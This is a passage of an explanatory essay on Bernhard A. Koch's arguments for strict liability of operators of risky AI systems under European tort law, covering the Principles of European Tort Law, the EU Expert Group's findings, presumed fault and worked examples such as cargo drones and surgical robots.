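# Bernhard A. Koch on strict liability for operators of risky AI systems

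## Fault liability and the problem of harm caused by opaque, autonomous AI

Tort law is the part of private law that governs when one person must pay for harm to another outside any contract between them. In Europe it usually starts from fault liability, under which the injured person gets compensation only if the defendant intended the harm or failed to take the care the situation required. Bernhard A. Koch, professor of civil law at the University of Innsbruck, argues that this is not enough for some uses of artificial intelligence. He thinks certain AI systems, though not AI in general, are so risky to operate that whoever runs them should pay for the resulting harm even if nobody was careless.

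Koch had written about liability without fault for more than two decades before he advised on AI. His Universität Innsbruck staff page, *Bernhard A. Koch*, lists a 1992 book on the boundaries of strict liability and the commentary on the strict liability chapter of the Principles of European Tort Law, a non-binding model law that a group of scholars published in 2005. From 2018 to 2020 he belonged to the European Commission's expert group on liability and new technologies, whose 2019 report recommended strict liability for some operators of risky technology. His survey of the field, "Liability for Emerging Digital Technologies: An Overview", appeared in the *Journal of European Tort Law* in 2020.

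Koch, who is named first, also wrote *Response of the European Law Institute to the Public Consultation* with Borghetti and five other colleagues. It is the European Law Institute's 2022 reply to the Commission's public consultation on product liability and AI. The institute (ELI) is an independent organisation that researches European law and recommends reforms. Its Council adopted the text, so the positions are the institute's, and Koch alone might have put some of them differently.

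### What a victim has to prove

If a delivery van knocks down a cyclist, fault liability requires her to prove that she suffered damage of a kind the law compensates, that the driver breached a duty of care (by driving too fast, say, or looking at a phone), and that this breach caused her injury. She bears the burden of proof on each point, so if the evidence leaves any of them open at the end of the trial, she loses, even if the driver really was careless. Countries differ in how much evidence they require. Koch and colleagues warn that such procedural differences already affect the outcome of claims where causation is uncertain.

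Strict liability removes the middle step. Some EU member states make the keeper of a car, the person who has control and use of it, strictly liable. There the cyclist needs to show only that the van was involved in the accident and that the accident harmed her, without reconstructing what the driver was doing. Koch and colleagues point out that these rules continue to apply to self-driving cars, because the car's involvement triggers liability whether a human or a computer was driving. The victim must still prove causation, and the keeper may have a defence such as force majeure, an overwhelming external event.

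Product liability lies between the two. Under the directive that the European Community adopted in 1985, a manufacturer pays for harm from a defective product whether or not it was careless. Lawyers, including the ELI authors, often call this strict liability as well, but the victim must prove that the product lacked the safety people are entitled to expect and that this defect caused the harm. She does not have to show which part failed or at what stage of design or manufacture something went wrong. For ordinary goods, it is often clear how much safety people can expect. Koch and colleagues give the example of a lawn mower, which everyone knows should not cut off parts of the user's body, but they doubt that anyone's expectations of an algorithm are equally clear.

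The EU has since overhauled the 1985 directive. Wagner (2024) writes in *Next Generation EU Product Liability* that the new directive widens the concept of a product to include software and related services, and takes account of the control that manufacturers keep over digital goods after sale. The ELI authors had argued for changes in both areas. A claimant can now bring a product claim over software itself, which was doubtful before, but the claim still requires a defect.

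### How five features of AI make proof harder

Koch and colleagues name five features of AI and connected technologies that strain these rules: complexity, increasing autonomy, opacity, vulnerability and openness. They concede that each may be only a matter of degree, but they worry about the size of the effects and about what happens when several features occur together.

Complexity mostly affects causation. An autonomous car or a surgical robot depends on software developers, algorithm designers, sensor makers, data providers and operators, who may never have coordinated. Some may be unknown to the rest. Harm can have several causes at once, or a series of them, as when one company sells a device, another updates its software and the user then changes the settings. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that tort law has long had rules for several wrongdoers and several causes, but they add that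 in a complex enough system the victim may be unable to attribute the damage to any one component or actor.

Autonomy makes it unclear whether anyone breached a duty at all. Lawyers developed the concepts of fault, intention and standard of care for human conduct, but a machine-learning system can do something harmful that no human decided on. Engineers train such a system on examples, from which it derives a rule for cases it has never met. If they train driving software on many pictures of oncoming traffic, none of which shows a lorry against a blazing sunset, the software may later misjudge that scene. Perhaps nobody was careless, because the engineers may have tested the software as thoroughly as anyone could ask, and the owner only switched the car on. The ELI authors ask to whom the law should attribute an outcome that the programming did not predetermine, and by what standard of care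 the system's operation should be assessed. Better evidence would not necessarily help the claimant, who might have every document in the case and find no human failing in any of them.

Opacity, by contrast, is a problem of evidence. Someone may well have been careless, perhaps in choosing the training data or monitoring the system, but the claimant cannot find the careless act. Users normally cannot see the instructions, weights and data on which a system operates. Disclosure would be of limited help, because these systems reach results by associating factors in ways that people often cannot explain even with full access to this information. Koch and colleagues conclude that the black-box character of AI may often make it impossible for a victim to prove a specific breach of duty. It also makes causation harder to prove, since a claimant who finds a lapse must still connect it with what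 the system did. For the same reason, it makes a defect harder to prove.

An open system continues to receive updates, exchange data with other systems and change its behaviour long after sale. The claimant in a fault case therefore has to show who owed which duty at the relevant time. The party at fault may be the producer that was slow to issue a security patch, a second producer whose own update no longer worked with the first, or the user who failed to install either. Product liability raises a similar problem of timing. The 1985 directive gave producers a defence if the defect probably did not exist when they put the product into circulation, which made sense when that happened only once. Koch and colleagues do not want the victim to have to prove whether a flaw was there from the start or came with an update.

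Vulnerability covers two weaknesses, dependence on data and exposure to cyberattack. With either, the immediate cause of the harm may be a third party's act rather than the defendant's. If a hacker takes over a surgical robot, the hospital and the manufacturer will blame the hacker, and the patient must prove that one of them ought to have secured the robot better (breach) and that better security would have kept the hacker out (causation). Wrong data from an outside supplier can lead to much the same dispute, even if nobody acted maliciously. The ELI paper adds that such harm can spread quickly through connected systems, such as a fleet of autonomous vehicles, though this affects the size of the loss more than the proof of it.

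### A flooded house

A small domestic accident shows how these difficulties combine. While the owners of a house are away for a week, their smart watering system runs without stopping and floods the ground floor. The system's software may be at fault. The humidity sensor, which the owners bought separately from another company, may have reported dry soil in a soaked garden, or a weather service may have supplied wrong data.

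The owners can prove their damage with photographs and a builder's invoice, but breach is harder to prove. They would have to name something that a careful maker of the watering system would have done and this one did not, such as building in a cut-off after a certain number of litres. To succeed against the sensor company, they would need to show a lapse in production or testing, and against the weather service, a lapse in checking its data. Even if they happen to learn that the sensor company skipped a test, they must still prove that the sensor kept the valve open, and the company will reply that the forecast alone would have done so. If the court finds all three explanations equally likely, the chance that any one defendant caused the damage is only one in three. Under any standard of proof that requires more than an even chance, the owners lose against all three, unless a special rule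 on multiple causes applies in their favour.

Each component may even have worked as its maker intended, and the flood may have come from how the components interacted. Koch and colleagues use the term "interconnectivity defects" for harm of this sort. Fault may then be impossible to prove, because there may be no careless person to find.

Product liability helps the owners with part of this problem. Had the sensor been built into the watering system, they could sue the system's manufacturer without knowing which part had failed. But they bought it separately, so there are two products and two producers. For such cases, the ELI authors take up a proposal from the 2019 expert report that where several elements form a "commercial and technological unit", the victim should have to prove only that the unit as a whole was defective. The ELI authors would confine the rule to producers who have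 contracts with each other, and they would count joint marketing, technical interdependence and the exclusivity of the combination as signs of such a unit. An all-purpose sensor bought off the shelf would probably not qualify.

Koch and colleagues would not make the owners rule out bad weather data as the cause. But they would let the manufacturer escape liability if it proved that outside data were responsible and that nobody could reasonably expect the product to filter them out. They would also exclude the supply of such data from product liability, partly because the customer usually has a contractual claim against the supplier. If the manufacturer's defence succeeds and the owners have no contract with the weather service, they must again prove fault.

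Under strict liability for operating watering systems, most of these questions would not arise in the owners' case, or in a flooded neighbour's case against them, because the water came out of the pipes. Whoever was liable would pay first and then try to recover the money from the sensor company or the weather service. Strict liability would not help if the flood might equally have come from a burst washing-machine hose, since causation would then be in doubt. The example shows how much less claimants would have to prove under such a rule, but not that garden equipment warrants one.

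### Whether existing law can cope

The ELI authors do not claim that these problems force a change in the law. After raising questions about autonomy, they write that "none of these questions are unanswerable", and they call a continuity approach, which would preserve the existing rules, a valid and legitimate option. They want legislators to weigh that option against others, including strict liability, compulsory insurance and compensation funds, considering the effects on innovation, costs and public acceptance.

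Continuity is worth taking seriously because several fairly modest measures would ease proof while leaving fault in place. If regulators spell out in advance what an operator must do, a claimant can compare the operator's conduct with those requirements. Legislators can also require operators to keep and disclose logs, and courts can presume that any log a defendant fails to produce would have supported the claim. Koch and colleagues are more hesitant about making defendants disprove causation. When causation is hard for one side to prove, it is usually hard for the other to disprove, so shifting the burden often decides the case. They repeat the factors that the 2019 expert report proposed for deciding whether to shift it, including the likelihood that the technology contributed to the harm and how far anyone can trace its processes afterwards.

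In the flooded house, a log of sensor readings, forecasts and valve commands might well show within an afternoon where the failure began, but it would not establish fault if nobody had been careless. Measures of this kind help a great deal with opacity and complexity but much less with autonomy, where there may be no breach to prove.

Fairness among victims is another reason for caution. Koch and colleagues ask why someone injured by a self-driving car should have an easier claim than someone injured by an ordinary car. They accept that there may be an answer, but they expect anyone who proposes a special regime to give it.

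Yet later in the same text they write that a fault-based regime "may appear illusory" for certain AI applications, since it may leave victims who deserve protection with too little compensation or none. Limiting the claim to "certain" applications leaves room for the view that existing law works tolerably for AI as a whole but fails in particular uses, and Koch's narrow thesis depends on something like that view. But the five features do not identify those uses. A system that recommends films can be as opaque as one that steers a lorry, and it endangers nobody. The features also give no reason to prefer strict liability to a rule that presumes fault and makes the defendant prove its care, which would also relieve the victim. We need a further premise, about the danger of what an operator runs, to justify making it pay when it did nothing wrong.

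## Koch's case for strict liability of operators and its basis in the Principles of European Tort Law

Koch's case for strict liability of operators draws a premise from the Principles of European Tort Law, which define the kind of danger that can make someone liable without fault. Koch helped draft them as a member of the European Group on Tort Law. In *Principles of European Tort Law*, Busnelli, Comandé and their colleagues in the Group present the text as a proposal for a future system of liability that could also guide national legislatures.

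### What Article 5:101 requires

Under the Principles, a person may have to pay for damage because of fault, because of an abnormally dangerous activity, or because an auxiliary such as an employee caused it. Under Article 5:101, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a "foreseeable and highly significant risk of damage" even when the person managing it takes all due care, and if it is not "a matter of common usage" (quoted in Oertel, 2024, *Strict Liability in the Principles of European Tort Law*). Whoever carries on such an activity is strictly liable for damage that is characteristic of the risk and results from it.

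When a quarry blasts rock, anyone can foresee that stones will fly, even if nobody can say where each one will land. Some will escape however careful the crew is. If a cheap net could catch them all, the blasting would not qualify for strict liability, and a quarry that didn't use the net would be at fault. Under the article's third paragraph, a risk may be significant because of "the seriousness or the likelihood of the damage", so a stone that could kill may be enough even if stones rarely leave the site. In *The Work of the European Group on Tort Law*, an account of the drafting, Koch (2003) describes dangerousness as a flexible standard that depends on the combination of the possible extent of the damage and its likelihood. Damage is characteristic of the risk if a stone breaks a neighbour's window, but not if a visitor slips on the stairs of the quarry's office.

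Common usage is the hardest element to apply because the Principles do not define it. According to Oertel, Koch's commentary on Article 5:101 excludes the pipelines that supply households with energy and water because they are an everyday matter. Very few companies run such networks, which suggests that an activity can be in common usage because everyone relies on it, even if hardly anyone does it.

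Article 5:101 also does not apply where another provision of the Principles, a national law or an international convention already imposes strict liability on the activity. Article 5:102 lets national legislatures create further strict liabilities for dangerous activities that are not abnormally dangerous. Unless national law provides otherwise, courts may also add categories by analogy to other sources of comparable risk. A judge could, for instance, extend strict liability for cars to heavy delivery robots, but not in every country. Koch wrote in 2003 that German law would not allow analogies to its separate strict liability statutes, and he complained that those statutes left out comparable risks such as motor boats and dams.

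### The argument in four steps

Koch has defended the elements of the argument in texts of different authorship. Put together, they run as follows:

1. Strict liability responds to a risk that remains when everyone takes care, and not to misconduct.
2. Some uses of AI create such a risk.
3. Whoever controls the risk and profits from running it should bear its cost.
4. That person should therefore pay once the victim shows that the technology was involved and caused the harm, whether or not anyone was careless.

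The first step comes from Koch alone, though he would probably find it too simple, since he wrote in 2003 that liability without fault has no single justification. Besides danger, he mentioned whether the harm could be avoided, how hard it is to prove either side's case, and the link between an activity's benefits and its burdens.

The main text for the second step is the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies' *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019), which is not Koch's work alone. Its ninth key finding is that strict liability is an appropriate response to the risks of emerging digital technologies if, for example, they are operated in non-private environments and "may typically cause ...". The experts measure significance by how often harm could occur and how severe it could be, much as Article 5:101 does. They deny that novelty alone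 justifies strict liability, and argue that some of these technologies are as dangerous as things already subject to it and that victims of similar dangers deserve similar treatment.

For now, the experts mainly have in mind machines that move in public spaces, such as vehicles and drones. They would add delivery and cleaning robots above a certain weight and speed, at least where these put other people at risk. In one of their examples, a robot that carries heavy parts around a factory leaves its path because its sensors malfunction, rolls out of the building and hits a passer-by. The passer-by should be able to claim compensation from the factory without proving that anyone there was at fault, even if the rules on motor vehicles do not cover the robot.

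This threshold is lower than that of Article 5:101. It requires only significant harm and does not exclude activities in common usage, whereas the article requires a "highly significant" risk. The experts also argue by analogy with familiar dangers rather than from accident figures, so the second step depends on how well the comparison holds in each case. Koch and colleagues are more guarded in the ELI response, writing that AI is often not inherently dangerous and that legislators "might" envisage strict liability for particular systems or situations in which the mere use of AI is inherently dangerous.

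The third step rests on the principle that someone who uses a dangerous object for his own advantage should also bear the disadvantages. In 2003 Koch regarded this principle as commonly accepted. The Expert Group discussed at length the objection that the owner of a self-driving car has no influence over a mistake in its software. Some considerations favoured holding the producer liable, since the producer can usually prevent a malfunction most cheaply. But the owner or user decides when, where and for what purpose to run the machine, and benefits directly from doing so. The experts added that if producers were strictly liable for operation, they would pass the cost of insurance on to owners through the price anyway. This last point seems to me weaker than the others, because if owners end up paying under either rule, it gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

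The fourth step extends to AI what already holds for cars, and Koch and colleagues expect strict liability for any new technology to work in much the same way. However, the technology's involvement alone would not satisfy Article 5:101. A pedestrian who trips over a delivery robot parked with its power off can show that a robot was involved, but her injury does not result from the danger of heavy machines that steer themselves. Victims also keep any fault-based claim they have.

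### Frontend and backend operators

The experts found the traditional concepts of owner, user and keeper unhelpful for these technologies. In their tenth key finding, they place strict liability on the operator, the person who controls the risk of running the technology and benefits from running it. Control can range from merely switching the machine on to setting its destination or next task. As a system becomes more autonomous, these actions determine less of what it does, and more depends on whoever keeps changing the software.

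For that reason the Expert Group distinguishes two operators in its eleventh finding. The frontend operator is the person who primarily decides on the use of the technology and benefits from it, such as the private owner of an autonomous car who uses it for shopping or business trips. The backend operator continuously defines the technology's features and supplies essential support. For the same car, this may be the manufacturer or another company that provides cloud navigation, updates the maps and driving software, and decides when the car needs maintenance. It also benefits, perhaps through fees or the data the car generates. A company that runs its own fleet of driverless taxis may be both the frontend and the backend operator.

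If the frontend and backend operators are different people, strict liability should fall on the one with more control over the risks. Benefit helps to identify an operator, but the experts do not use it to choose between two operators because it is so hard to quantify. They expect that the frontend operator will very often have more control, but not where a provider keeps so much continuous control that it can best reduce and insure the risk.

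An injured cyclist cannot tell which operator had greater control. She might need to find out who changed which software and when, and strict liability was attractive partly because it spared victims such inquiries. The experts recognize this difficulty and would ideally have the legislature name the liable operator in advance. For cars at automation levels 4 and 5, where no human has to be ready to take over, they suggest the provider who runs the system and enters the vehicle in the national register. That provider would take out the insurance and recover the premiums through its fees. Without some such rule, I doubt that the test of greater control would work well for victims.

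In their twelfth finding, the experts want legislators to reconsider certain defences in traffic laws. Some of these laws release the liable person if the accident was unavoidable, or presuppose that the car has a driver. Such rules make little sense for a vehicle whose driver is really a passenger. If a court accepted an unforeseeable software error as an unavoidable event, the victim would lose much of the protection of strict liability.

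### The keeper of a car as a precedent

Strict liability is already common in the law of road accidents. Oertel finds that only a few European jurisdictions base liability for such accidents on fault, among them England, Ireland and Italy, where the law presumes fault in Italy's case. Germany, France, Austria, the Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Denmark and Greece are among those with strict liability. Where a strict liability law makes the keeper liable, it also covers self-driving cars, so Koch's conclusion already holds for the most familiar autonomous machine without special legislation on AI.

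*Comparative Law Study on Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Geistfeld, Karner and Koch, 2023) examines how far existing law reaches beyond cars. Ernst Karner and Koch wrote the European part, which uses three test cases: autonomous vehicles; autonomous lawnmowers and combine harvesters; and drones. The preface dates the manuscript to November 2020, so the study describes the law as it stood then.

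According to Karner and Koch, national strict liability regimes differ widely in whom they hold liable, which risks they cover, whether courts may extend them by analogy, and which defences and compensation they allow. For cars, they also examine whether a technical defect excludes liability and what happens after a hack. National rules diverge further on drones. Some countries have a strict liability regime specifically for them. In others, some drones may fall under strict liability for aircraft or means of transport, or under a general strict liability rule. Elsewhere, no specific regime applies. A person hit by a falling drone may therefore have to prove fault in one country but not in another.

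The strict liability of car keepers supports the third step of the argument better than the second. These laws show that European legislatures will hold the person in control liable for an accident they could not have prevented. However, the legislatures did so for an obvious danger, and it remains to be shown whether a particular robot is comparably dangerous.

### A drone drops its load on a greenhouse

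Askeland (2025), in *Basis of Liability for Damage to Property Caused by Artificial Intelligence*, describes a case to which Article 5:101 can be applied. A drone is carrying a heavy object on a journey determined by AI software. It drops the object on a greenhouse, causing property damage and operating losses of 200,000 Norwegian kroner. Askeland asks whether the software's manufacturer is liable under Norwegian law, and he argues for strict liability. The analysis below instead applies Article 5:101 to the business that flies the drone, and is neither Askeland's nor Koch's.

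Most European legal systems impose strict liability for damage that aircraft cause on the ground. If such a national rule covers this drone, Article 5:101 does not apply and the grower does not need it. This example assumes that no such rule exists.

It is foreseeable that a flying machine may drop what it carries, even if nobody could have predicted the software's mistake. The risk is also highly significant if the object is heavy enough to kill someone. A drone that delivers letters would not pose the same risk. It does not matter that the object broke only glass this time, because the test under the article is how dangerous the activity is, not how large the actual loss was.

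It is less clear whether a serious risk remains despite due care. If the business could have routed the drone around the greenhouse and anything else worth protecting at little cost, the remaining risk may be small and the grower should sue for fault. If the route has to cross buildings, and the software may still fail in situations its developers could not test, a serious risk remains even if everyone is careful. To decide this, a court would want to know how often such drones drop their loads, but the example does not include that information.

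Damage from a falling load is characteristic of carrying loads through the air. The grower's operating losses result from the broken greenhouse, so they are not the free-standing financial losses that strict liability typically excludes. How much of them the grower recovers depends on the rules on damages.

The remaining question is whether the activity is a matter of common usage, which depends on how the court describes it. Flying a drone is now a common hobby, but flying heavy freight over other people's buildings under software control is not common. The second description seems better because the danger comes from the freight. Under that description, the business would be liable to the grower under Article 5:101, with some doubt about due care. If another company continuously controls the navigation, the grower might have to consider which of the two carries on the activity, a problem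 the article does not address.

### What happens when the technology becomes common

The result might not last. If cargo drones deliver most people's groceries in ten years, their operators could compare themselves with the water companies in Koch's commentary and argue that the activity is a matter of common usage. If they succeeded, the later and much more numerous victims would have to prove fault, while the early ones would have had a strict liability claim, even though a falling object would be just as dangerous to both groups.

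The exception was a compromise. Koch recounts that he and Helmut Koziol, another Austrian member, first drafted a broad general clause modelled on a Swiss reform proposal. A majority of the Group initially accepted it, but a somewhat different set of members attended a later meeting and decided that it needed substantial revision. English law almost always required fault, even for traffic accidents, and any clause that included such common risks seemed unacceptable for England. The Group settled on a narrower rule covering what English law already accepted. Koch conceded that this might not be "an ideal solution".

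Oertel objects that the exception removes from Article 5:101 activities, such as driving cars and running pipelines, for which many European countries impose strict liability. Even England does so by statute for the pipes of licensed water suppliers. Askeland notes that Norway's Supreme Court recognised strict liability in a water pipeline case as early as 1905. Oertel's own clause has no common-usage test and would have courts weigh factors including the likelihood and extent of damage, insurability, who benefits, and the danger that each party creates for the other. He lists aircraft as an example of a strict liability risk but treats AI as an open case that lawyers should still test against these common principles.

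The exception for activities in common usage makes some sense where the risk is mutual. When everybody drives, each driver endangers the others about as much as they endanger him, and it is not obvious why one of them should pay without fault. But common usage is a poor guide to whether a risk is mutual. The grower's greenhouse poses no threat to the drone, however many drones there are. If cargo drones become so reliable that little risk remains, their operators should escape strict liability for that reason. Article 5:101 already provides for this by requiring a highly significant risk.

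In *Introduction*, Winiger (2024) reports that the Group's members regard strict liability as the most urgent part of the Principles to revise. They began drafting new provisions in 2023 and would probably send them to outside experts for review. He gives no new wording and no date for its adoption. In the meantime, Article 5:102 allows legislatures to keep a common activity under strict liability, but then the victim's protection comes from national law. The Principles therefore support Koch's view that a serious risk can justify liability without fault, but their text would protect victims of AI less than he would.

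### Equal treatment of victims

The other objection, which the ELI paper itself raises, concerns fairness among victims. Where the keeper of any car is strictly liable, the victim of a self-driving car has no advantage, since someone hit by an ordinary car has the same claim. The difficulty arises in countries such as England, where if strict liability applied only to self-driving cars, people run over by human drivers would still have to prove fault.

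Even there the difference may be smaller than it looks. Oertel observes that English judges set the standard of care for drivers so high that a learner must drive as well as a skilled and experienced driver. A victim of ordinary traffic can therefore often establish fault. Because a self-driving car has no driver whose conduct a court could judge by that standard, its victim might well be worse off than the victim of an ordinary car, and strict liability could then restore equality.

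The Expert Group itself also argues for strict liability on grounds of equal treatment, since it wants similar liability for comparable risks. By the same argument, if an AI-guided drone with a heavy load warrants strict liability, so does a human-piloted drone with the same load, unless the software makes a dropped load more likely or harder to prevent. German law does make such a distinction for particularly slow motor vehicles, which are exempt from strict liability unless, as Oertel notes, they are autonomous. A legislator who wants a distinction of this kind owes the victims of ordinary machines a reason beyond the mere presence of AI.

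Strict liability is harder to justify where the technology makes accidents rarer. Koch and colleagues remark that making claims easier may seem counter-intuitive for a technology that people associate with lower risk. They suggest that a special regime for AI may matter more for recourse, when the person whom the victim has sued seeks reimbursement from the producer. On that view, the cyclist would have the same claim against the car's keeper whether a person or an AI system was driving, and the special rules would help to settle who bears the loss after she is compensated.

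## Where Koch draws the line between strict and fault liability for AI

Koch and his co-authors draw the line according to how people use AI, with little regard to the technology itself. In the ELI response, they explain that the danger of AI varies with the area and extent of its use, and they consider a uniform regime for every application overreaching. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies had likewise concluded in 2019 that no single solution could fit the whole range of risks.

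### Why "high-risk" does not mean dangerous

The EU's AI Act, still a draft when the ELI replied to the Commission, requires measures such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight for the AI systems it classes as high-risk. Koch and colleagues doubt that this classification would justify making the operators of those systems strictly liable, since a high-risk system under the draft would probably not count as inherently dangerous for that reason alone.

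Their introduction suggests why by distinguishing the traditional safety risks of injury and property damage from risks to fundamental rights, such as discrimination, manipulation and exploitation. The Act's high-risk category includes both kinds. It covers safety components of some regulated products, but also software used to sift job applications, mark exams or assess whether someone can repay a loan.

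Suppose a hiring tool marks down applicants who have taken a career break, and a woman loses a job she would otherwise have got. Her loss may well be larger than that of a pedestrian whose leg is broken when a heavy cleaning robot mounts a kerb, but strict liability would do little for her because it typically excludes purely financial loss. To help her, a legislator would also have to change which losses count, and Koch and colleagues advise against that. Only some member states compensate the loss of a chance, and some are reluctant to compensate purely financial loss. Koch and colleagues would deal with biased recruitment software separately from any general tort rule on AI. EU equality law already makes discrimination easier for her to prove, because once she establishes facts that suggest it, the employer must prove that there was none.

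In *Artificial intelligence and civil liability*, Soyer and Tettenborn reach a similar result for these two cases by looking at the kind of harm. They propose strict liability for death and personal injury, and a special fault-based regime for injuries to dignity or reputation, so they would not need to ask whether a particular machine is dangerous. The results differ when a surgical robot injures a patient, because Soyer and Tettenborn propose strict liability for that injury, while the Expert Group doubts that it is appropriate.

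### Articles 4:201 and 4:202 of the Principles

Many liability rules fall between strict liability and fault liability where the victim must prove everything. Dutch courts, for example, demand almost superhuman skill of drivers who injure their passengers, so a claim that formally rests on fault works much like strict liability. Koch's chapter "The Grey Zone Between Fault and Strict Liability – and Where to Place AI", in the edited volume *Liability for AI* (2023), covers this area. He groups the arguments under six headings: the damage, causation, the activity that causes harm, the defendant's interests, loss adjustment and public policy. Danger is therefore only one factor that can move a case towards strict liability.

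Under Article 4:201 of the Principles, however, only danger counts. A court may decide, "in light of the gravity of the danger presented by the activity", to make the defendant prove that it took due care. The gravity depends on how serious and how likely the possible damage is. Article 5:101, the rule on abnormally dangerous activities, uses the same two factors but requires a higher level of danger. It is unclear how much lower the level may be under Article 4:201. An earlier draft gave wild animals, dogs, buildings, cycling and downhill skiing as examples, but the Group left them out of the final text.

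Reversing the burden of proof matters when the court cannot establish whether the defendant was careful, because it then decides as if he was not. Article 4:201 would therefore help people hit by cargo drones once these were in common usage, since a court could still require the operator to prove its care. This is a poor substitute for strict liability where the danger alone would justify liability, because an operator that proves it was careful pays nothing.

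According to his Universität Innsbruck page, Koch wrote the commentary on Article 4:202, which covers enterprise liability. The article applies to anyone who runs a lasting enterprise for economic or professional purposes and uses helpers or technical equipment. That person is liable for harm caused by a defect in the enterprise or its output unless he proves that he met the required standard of conduct. A defect is any departure from what people may reasonably expect of the enterprise, its products or its services.

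If a warehouse's automated gate closes on a visiting van, the van's owner has to show that gates at a properly run warehouse do not do this. She does not have to identify a careless employee or a faulty line of code. The company must then prove that it chose, maintained and supervised the system properly. The article does not require any special danger, so it could apply to a lot of commercial AI that isn't considered hazardous, but it does not apply to the private owner of a machine.

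### Presuming a breach of duty

Koch and colleagues suggest similar rules for AI. The law would presume that the person behind the system had breached an objective duty of care, meaning the care expected of anyone in that role, unless that person proved otherwise. They think this might strike the right balance between no effective liability and strict liability regardless of the degree of danger.

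They give three reasons for the presumption. First, the black-box problem may hide a breach in the programming, design, monitoring or safeguards on connections with other systems. Second, they expect the presumption to improve conduct, since designers and producers who may have to prove their care have a reason to build in safeguards and ways to explain how a loss came about. Third, the standard can keep up with the technology, because defendants must show that they did everything reasonable given what people knew at the time.

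The evidential argument seems the best of these. A hospital may not know why its software did something, but it knows what it bought, whom it trained and which updates it installed. That also helps to explain why Koch and colleagues are readier to shift the burden of proving fault than the burden of proving causation, where both sides may know equally little. The argument from incentives works better against producers than against operators, since a café that rents a serving robot cannot redesign it. Under the adaptable standard, if the robot makes an error that nobody could have prevented, a careful operator rebuts the presumption and the victim bears the loss.

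The authors want legislators to use such presumptions cautiously, and they endorse the Expert Group's key finding 27. Under that finding, the victim must first prove that the technology caused the harm. The defendant then has to disprove fault if it would be disproportionately difficult and costly to establish the standard of care and prove its breach.

Key finding 27 reverses the burden of proving fault because proof is difficult, whereas Article 4:201 allows a reversal because the activity is gravely dangerous. Koch contributed to both texts. An opaque accounting program that corrupts a client's files might satisfy key finding 27, even though it puts nobody in physical danger. A well-documented crane poses a grave danger, but fault is easy to prove. A legislator who accepted either reason as sufficient would reverse the burden far more often than one who required both.

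### The comparison with animals

Koch and colleagues find a precedent in the law on animals. A dog has some will of its own and may behave in ways it was not trained to. Its behaviour may also result from years of handling, which nobody can reduce to a single careless act. Many European laws therefore presume that the keeper was careless and let him prove otherwise. Article 56 of the Swiss Code of Obligations, for example, releases a keeper from liability if he proves that he took all due care in keeping and supervising the animal. Koch and colleagues think this proof should be harder for more dangerous animals.

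The comparison with animals works well for unpredictability but less well for control. A dog's keeper has usually trained the dog, or at least lived with it, whereas a robot's owner often receives a finished system that another company keeps changing. Nor do all countries apply presumed fault to animals. German law makes the keeper of a pet strictly liable and allows proof of due care only for animals that serve the keeper's work or livelihood. Presumed fault is therefore a familiar way to deal with autonomous behaviour, but a legislator who preferred strict liability could also cite the law on animals.

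### AI in place of a human helper

Under vicarious liability, a hospital is often liable when a surgeon it employs makes a mistake, even if it chose and supervised the surgeon well. In key finding 18, the Expert Group proposes that an operator who uses autonomous technology in place of a human helper should be liable to the same extent. In its example, a surgical robot harms a patient through an unforeseeable malfunction, although the hospital complied with every duty of care. A claim based on ordinary or presumed fault would fail, but the Expert Group would hold the hospital liable. Koch and colleagues support the proposal, which does not require the robot to be especially dangerous.

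In many countries the principal is liable only if the helper misbehaved, and it is not obvious what would count as misbehaviour by a machine. The experts discussed this without reaching a final conclusion, but they found it most convincing to judge the machine at first by the standard for humans (key finding 19). Under that standard, a surgical robot misbehaves if it makes a cut twice as long as a human surgeon would have made.

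Once machines prevent harm better than people do, the comparison should be with similar technology on the market. A surgical robot's cut may be shorter than a surgeon's but longer than the best robot's. The experts then ask whether the hospital ought to have bought a better robot, as they would with an X-ray machine. Because that question is about the hospital's own care, vicarious liability comes close to ordinary fault liability, and the patient may lose some of the advantage that key finding 18 was meant to give him.

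Whether a court looks at the single operation or the robot's overall record also matters, because a robot with fewer complications than any surgeon may still make a cut that no surgeon would make. The experts' example compares individual cuts, which seems right, since a good average does not excuse injuring a particular patient.

Because the rule copies national law, it has the same gaps. Outside contracts and similar relationships, for example, Austria's Civil Code makes a principal liable only for a helper who is unfit for the task or whom the principal knows to be dangerous. If a normally reliable robot makes one mistake and hurts a stranger, its operator might escape liability, just as the employer of a normally reliable worker would. A patient who has a contract with a hospital would be better off, because the hospital would be fully liable for its helper's fault. Koch and colleagues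 would keep these differences because they do not want rules on AI to disrupt national systems more than necessary.

### Logs, duties and the burden of proving causation

Some measures, such as defining duties of care in advance, help a victim without changing the basis of liability. In key finding 16, the Expert Group lists three such duties for operators: choosing the right system for the task, monitoring it and maintaining it. A retailer that keeps its delivery drones flying in a foreseeable storm is at fault, whether or not it is also strictly liable for the drones.

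Breaching a safety rule can also shift the burden of proof. If hackers break into a home network in a way typical of poorly secured devices, and the victim shows that her internet-connected kettle did not meet a legal cybersecurity standard, the kettle's producer would have to prove that the hackers got in through another device. The experts rejected the converse rule, a presumption in favour of companies that had complied, because the technology changes quickly and providers should react to new threats sooner than any rule-maker can.

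Producers would have to build in logging only where records are typically essential and the duty is proportionate. This would include self-driving cars, because accidents are frequent and severe and the extra equipment adds little to the price, but not a talking doll, whose log would have to record the child's conversations to be useful. To show what happens when an owner withholds a log, the experts describe two self-driving cars that collide after negotiating which should enter a lane first. If one owner refuses to disclose her car's log, the court presumes that her car signalled the other to go first and then entered the lane itself. If the car never recorded the data, she can pass the loss on to the producer.

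Under key finding 26, the factors for easing the burden of proving causation include a known defect, the severity of the harm, and whether the likely causes lie within one party's sphere. Suppose a delivery robot injures a pedestrian, and the evidence suggests a 35 per cent chance that the retailer missed an update and a 30 per cent chance that its staff overloaded the robot. The remaining 35 per cent covers outside causes, such as hackers or teenagers who jumped on the robot. Neither of the retailer's possible failings is more likely than not to have caused the accident, but together they reach 65 per cent, so the retailer might have to prove that neither did. Adding the probabilities together would not have helped the owners of the flooded house, because the three possible culprits were separate companies.

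### Placing five uses

The Expert Group would apply strict liability to delivery robots heavy and fast enough to hurt people on a pavement. It thinks strict liability may not suit stationary robots in a confined environment, such as surgical robots, because they endanger few people, most of whom have other protection. Patients have a contract with the hospital, and factory workers have compensation schemes. Without strict liability, patients can also rely in part on vicarious liability.

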